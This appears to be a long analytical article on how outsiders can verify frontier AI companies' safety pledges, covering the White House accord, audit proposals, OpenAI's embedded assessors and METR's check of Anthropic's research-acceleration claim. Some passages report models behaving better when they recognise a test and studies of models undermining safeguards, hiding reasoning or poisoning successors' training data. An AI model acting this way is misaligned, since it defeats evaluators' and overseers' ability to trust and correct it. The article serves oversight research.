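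The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who would sit on it.

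Critics accepted the safeguards but objected that they were not compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the measures sensible, but argues that a pledge that relies on the words "believe" and "should" won't slow anyone down while racing ahead is rewarded more than avoiding safety failures. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The accord itself concedes that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

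The accord has no penalties, but legislators and journalists can use it to question six named companies. The text initially had no deadlines, so they could hardly accuse any company of being late.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The White House published dates on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. Musk had signed the September accord for xAI, but the White House statement lists SpaceX instead. Stan sets out five dated pledges. The table sorts them from easiest to hardest to check and adds a sixth row for the aim of the internal team and the auditor.

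| Pledge | Deadline | Could an outsider confirm it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, by reading the announcement | Whether the timeline is demanding |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the auditor confirms it | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Partly, if the company says who is on it | Whether the company has only renamed an existing team |
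| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Partly, if the directors confirm the meeting | Whether a missed meeting would break the pledge |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them or shows them to someone | How low a minimum can be |
| Monitor model safety | None | Not until someone defines it | What counts as safe, and as monitoring |

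By early January it should be fairly clear whether each company has hired an auditor. A company could name the firm, and the firm could confirm that it had signed a contract. But a company could meet the pledge even if the auditor had seen nothing by then. Meeting the pledge is also weak evidence that the audit will be credible, which depends largely on the auditor's independence and access.

Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, or find that the company had written them to match what it already did.

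The auditor's task has also become less precise. In September the companies agreed that an auditor would assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety". An auditor can test whether a particular control works, but "model safety" could refer to anything from hacking to the advice a chatbot gives a distressed teenager.

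The companies could fix this by defining one measurable part of the job. For example, each could promise that every month the auditor will stage 100 attempts by a model to reach a system it has no permission to use, and will publish how many the company's monitoring caught within 15 minutes. Anyone could then tell whether a company had kept its promise and compare its results with its competitors'.

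The pledge about the oversight committee has a different weakness. In September the companies agreed to have an independent committee oversee their controls. In their December statement they said they "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, so if it doesn't meet, a company can say it tried.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Scoring becomes harder when a company changes its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic originally promised to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures, regardless of what its competitors did.

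Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. The new text separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to be bound by unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead.

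The argument about competitors has some merit, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping put the company at a disadvantage. If a company can drop a promise once competition makes it hard to keep, outsiders should give less weight to its next one.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He took it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

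The revision made Anthropic's promise about pausing harder to check. Under the old policy, an outsider with access could have checked whether a model had reached a danger threshold and was still in training without the required safeguards. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Outsiders can't easily show that the leaders believed otherwise.

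Other parts of the new policy are easier to check than before. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see whether a report is late. A rubric that counted promises with public evidence could give the new policy a higher score than the old one, even though Anthropic dropped the promise that would have constrained it most.

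Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own threshold. Whether the new policy is consistent with that promise depends on how one reads "threshold", and the Seoul text did not name anyone to settle the question.

### What version histories add

Scoring a company only against its current promises can reward it for weakening them. Suppose a company has made 30 promises and kept 15, for a score of 50%. If it deletes five of the promises it hasn't kept, its score rises to 60%, although its conduct hasn't changed. A scorer can avoid this by keeping the original list and counting deleted promises separately.

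To score a developer against its past commitments, a scorer needs the old texts. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep in the site. A version history keeps each text with the dates when it applied, so a scorer can judge a model released in 2025 by the policy in force at the time. A change log lists what the company changed and, ideally, why.

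The dates of policy changes can be as informative as their wording. Anthropic's policy history shows that on 14 May 2025 it amended the security standard for its next level of safeguards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it had put those safeguards in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have concluded that the old standard was unrealistic, or it may have lowered the standard because it was about to miss it. The history doesn't show which explanation is right, but few outsiders would have known to raise the question without it.

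A company writes its own change log and can leave things out or describe a weaker promise as a clarification. Outsiders can guard against this by saving copies of the company's policies and comparing them line by line, as reporters did when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Policies are short enough for one person to do this in an afternoon. But this works only for published texts, so a company that keeps its minimum standards for the White House accord private could revise them without anyone outside noticing.

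## Outside evaluators with access to non-public evidence

Developers can't safely publish much of the evidence about their safety work, because it includes model weights, personal or licensed training data, and security details. They also use some models only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders can't test them through public products.

Published test results also have gaps, and readers can't tell whether the developer left out or softened unfavourable findings. One solution is for an outside evaluator, independent of the developer, to examine the confidential material and tell the public which claims it supports. Shareholders rely on financial auditors similarly, since few of them could obtain or understand a company's bank records.

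*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for giving outside evaluators access to AI developers' non-public evidence. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Some of the 2026 paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would get more business if audits became more common, including the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions, and an insurance firm, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC).

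### Checking claims and judging practices

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company says and also to judge its practices against a standard. If a company says it tested a model for two weeks before release, an auditor can check that against its records, but needs a standard to judge whether two weeks was enough. An auditor could confirm every claim a company makes and still conclude that its practices were inadequate.

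The standard can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. The law currently offers little, because most rules require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much about its contents. The paper also says that outside evaluators have so far mostly measured what models can do. They have verified few specific claims, partly because companies' claims have been too vague.

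### How an audit works

An audit of the kind the paper proposes has roughly seven steps:

1. Scope. The auditor and the company sign a contract listing the claims, systems and risks that the audit will cover. The auditor can widen the inquiry if it finds something unexpected.
2. Access. At a minimum, the auditor can send the model questions and read its answers. Deeper access may include the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), its weights, versions without safeguards, training records and notes of meetings. The auditor may have to read the most sensitive material at the company's offices.
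3. Tests and interviews. The auditor writes down its questions and criteria before it sees any results. It runs its own tests, repeats some of the company's, and confirms that customers use the same model. It also asks staff how they make decisions in practice and compares their answers with the written policy.
4. Factual correction. The company reads a draft, points out errors and supplies missing evidence. The auditor records the objections and how it dealt with them. An arbitrator can settle disputes.
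5. Redaction. The company's board receives the full report. The company removes confidential details from the public version, and the auditor states whether what remains is a fair summary.
6. Publication. The public version gives the scope, anything the auditor couldn't examine, the conclusions, and how much confidence they deserve.
7. Expiry. Each conclusion lists the conditions on which it depends, such as a particular model and set of safeguards, and lapses when they change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, but it would need automated monitoring for software that changes daily.

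Current practice gives companies more control than this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results. A company needs a chance to correct errors and protect secrets, but a right of approval also lets it block criticism. METR disclosed the condition at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

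METR has also shown how an evaluator can make redactions easier to trust. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed on its behalf the kinds of material it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers can't confirm this, but the assurance comes from METR rather than OpenAI.

### Why audit the whole company

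An audit can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. In one, the auditor examines a public chatbot with strong safeguards while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. In another, the company changes the system after the audit, for instance by relaxing a filter or letting the model use a new tool.

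A model might also pass a test of any single conversation but still help an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Finally, a company may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and the weights work without those safeguards.

The paper therefore asks auditors to examine three things together: a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and the way it makes decisions.

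Such a broad inquiry could overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also argues an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few evaluators could meet that standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI for specialised outside organisations, including government institutes.

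### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in how much an auditor can see, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company is unsafe.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could conclude | Feasible by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly on one system | Most of what the company says | It found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Yes. Evaluators had completed early examples by January |
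| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal documents and interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rules for a release | Partly. The paper expected this level by mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to everything relevant and constant monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | No. Possibly early 2027 |
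| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by several separate teams, including checks of the hardware | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company obeyed agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | No. Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. The authors guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

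The levels differ mainly in whether an auditor can detect deception. At the two lower levels an auditor can catch carelessness, but a company that hides a system or falsifies its records might pass almost as easily as an honest one, so passing is weak evidence of honesty. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so outsiders would still have to trust even those companies on some important points.

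The public may assume that "audited" means much more than it does. The paper concedes that some other professions wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because they promise only reasonable assurance while many people think a clean audit rules out fraud. Stating the assurance level in every report would help, but only if readers know what the number means.

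### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot.

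The assignments are fairly narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo planned to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

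NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team and OpenAI hasn't approved that employee in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee with a serious worry might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

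Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because employees don't normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo, one of its assessors, disagreed about the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

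If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do what it announced, because seeing only one part of training wouldn't cover internal use. Outsiders would need to see the agreed scope and a record of the access to settle the matter. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. An evaluator without that right might have had to publish a reassuring result about a small part of the system or say nothing.

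Embedding can also weaken auditors' independence, even when access is generous. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet auditors can't interview staff properly from a distance. Financial auditing firms try to stop auditors getting too close to clients by regularly replacing the partner in charge of each client's audit, and AI evaluators could do the same if they had enough people.

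### Who pays the auditor

The Transparency Coalition, which supports audits, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. But financial auditors can have conflicts of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees if it upset Enron, and it was auditing arrangements it had helped design.

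Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. An AI auditor takes a similar risk if it accepts a company's own list of its models.

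The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

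The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI company is careful. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

AI evaluators currently get their money from philanthropists and AI companies. An evaluator that takes no fee from a company can still fear losing access to its next model. Philanthropic funding also attracts criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest considering payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but don't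 choose between them. An insurer would lose money if an auditor missed an expensive risk, but would have less reason to care about harms that its policies didn't cover.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can get the wrong answer if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. According to Krywko, the average effect was small, but models tended to answer apparent AI company employees more cautiously and reason for longer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the problem is harder to spot. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI also showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

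Even rare recognition of this kind could matter in a safety test. Suppose a model breaks a serious rule once in 200 tasks during ordinary use, but only once in 2,000 when it suspects a test. An auditor who ran 1,000 tasks would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no violations if the model suspected nothing, but about a 61% chance if it recognised the test. Running more tests that the model recognised would give a more precise estimate of its violation rate when it suspects a test, but not of its rate in ordinary use.

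Volkswagen's cars similarly behaved differently during emissions tests, although in their case the company had programmed them to cheat. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Chiodo likewise wants auditors to sample models' behaviour without the models detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor with access to internal records could both test a model and review its real work, then compare its behaviour in the two. Auditors also need to keep some test questions secret, because a company could otherwise train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

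### Audits that change nothing

California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people or protect companies more than the public.

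CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to get audits of certain AI hiring tools. CDT considers the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in hiring decisions, and employers judge that for themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law, decided it didn't apply to them, or didn't use such tools.

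In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities, and a duty to fix what auditors find. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that she was still making this argument in late November.

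Aviation supports her argument that an inspection regime can exist and still fail. US regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress limited this self-certification in 2020. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could also make things worse if a law protected companies from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people.

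Supporters can point to safety problems that government institutes in Britain and the United States found in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before release. The developers had no legal duty to act, so audits can help a company that wants to improve, though Bogen's extra measures matter most for a company that doesn't. OpenAI says outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", and it has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators.

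### Who checks the auditors

The White House accord requires an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose business ties before they start, meet minimum qualifications and accept outside review of their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from such rules, but they would still address the kind of conflict of interest that arose at Enron, where readers needed to know how much the auditor earned from consulting.

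*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further on financial independence, saying that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that audit firms should avoid depending on one client. Other fields often consider a client a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories would get about 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same amount. AI auditors may therefore need a higher limit or clients outside the small group of leading developers.

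Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, create a similar problem. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because those people recently worked for the companies that build them. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting recent employees do narrow technical work while someone else leads the audit.

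An accreditation scheme could test auditors' basic knowledge and offer specialist certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity or biological risk. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could repeat audits and withdraw accreditation, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. That board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors treating audits as checklists and missing details, which shows that auditors need oversight but that oversight doesn't solve the problem.

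The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each company, so that companies would not hire their own. This resembles the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so the least careful companies might stay out unless a law or their customers gave them a reason to join.

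A government body would need protection from political pressure too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the members of an oversight board, so that no single government could control it. Those governments would first have to agree on what the auditors should check.

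## A worked case: Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up its research

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models might pose. One of these was automated research, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests. The central claim, quoted by Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), was that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Over the next three months the evaluator METR checked this claim against Anthropic's internal data.

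The claim has a clear threshold, but it doesn't define the pace of research, which could mean how much work staff finish in a week or how quickly the models improve. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) read the claim as comparing Anthropic's present speed with the speed it would have without AI. Nobody can observe the speed without AI, so anyone who checks the claim has to estimate it.

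### Why a factor of two mattered

If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the gains could compound and leave people less time to test each model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore includes a warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic crosses the threshold when:

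1. It observes or expects overall progress in its models' capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because the first condition covers what Anthropic expects, the company could cross the threshold before its pace had doubled. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and measures itself against it, which gives the company a reason to find that it is just below the threshold.

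### METR's earlier reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is funded by donations, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk documents for almost a year. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had considered nine ways these models might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It argued that the models were too unreliable at long tasks to do so, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

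Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from its tests. Staff also answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how well monitoring would work. A draft of METR's review listed 23 issues and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. METR had run its own tests of the models on software tasks, but otherwise relied mostly on what Anthropic showed it, including the company's checklist answers.

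In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, but METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, but the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

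METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and said that it would probably have disagreed from Anthropic's report alone. An outside review can thus find that a claim is true but that the developer hasn't shown it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The August claim about a factor of two addressed this gap.

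After the criticism, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised people to read the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic still relied substantially on internal evidence that readers could see only in summary.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined the speed-up itself from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work in total. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

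The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, and the company's forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models, so it had to take their benchmark scores from Anthropic's records.

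### How METR measured the pace

A single benchmark can't show whether models are improving faster, because a test that was hard in 2024 may be easy now. METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the actual results. In simplified form, a model's expected score is:

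1 / (1 + *e*^−(*C* − *D*))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% if its capability is one point higher, 95% if it is three points higher, and 98% if it is four points higher. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them. But once a model scores 95%, another point of capability adds only about three percentage points, so a few faulty questions could distort the result. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to this ceiling.

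METR then compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. Including these models affected the result, and Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

The table compares each estimate with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

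| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

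At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it previously would have in about 23 months. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, which matter at least as much. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what can be established from the index.

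METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case 1.4 could be an underestimate. Most of the METR team settled on an overall figure of about two, but some members disagreed.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR said progress on messier work might be slower. A model can get much better at writing and running experiments without getting much better at deciding which ones are worth running.

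### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also describes the 80% as tentative. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

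In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate also doesn't measure how fast models improve, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment, argues that staff could work about ten times faster while models improve only twice as fast. Models improve through better methods as well as more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the researchers'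 speed, so they must work four to nine times faster. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required speedup to around ten times.

This shows that the poll and the benchmarks could both be right. It does little to confirm either, because Cotra accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

### Whether the August claim was true

On 5 November 2026, METR published the assessment of Anthropic's pace in October and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the August claim. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

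METR could compare the public report with a private version. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main measures implied a factor of 1.97.

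Anthropic's estimate was so close to the threshold that "not yet" conveyed more certainty than the company had. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve centered on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but readers of the public version could not tell that the question was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

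The claim may still have been literally true. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying its pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same 80% share, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace for AI alone to double it. This calculation probably understates AI's effect, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period.

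The threshold in Anthropic's policy is easier to cross than this. It requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The policy refers to "overall" progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The policy also compares progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR acknowledged that its comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 15% higher than the one METR used, a doubling on METR's measure would be only about 1.7 times the earlier rate under the policy.

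METR's estimate of about two is for October, when Anthropic's models were more advanced than in August, so a doubling by then doesn't prove that the August claim was false. The comparison with the private report is stronger evidence against the wording, because it concerns what Anthropic believed when it published the claim.

### Who controlled what METR published

Anthropic's control over METR's publications varied between engagements. METR had also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence could appear, but METR said none had editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that in October 2026 Anthropic still had the right to block a separate review of its August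 report.

| Work | What Anthropic controlled | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Redactions in its own risk report | The redactions were small and reasonable |
| Four-company report, early 2026 | Which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | Any missing information that mattered to the conclusions was noted in the text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Publication itself, and any part of the text | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
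| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Any non-public information in the text | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

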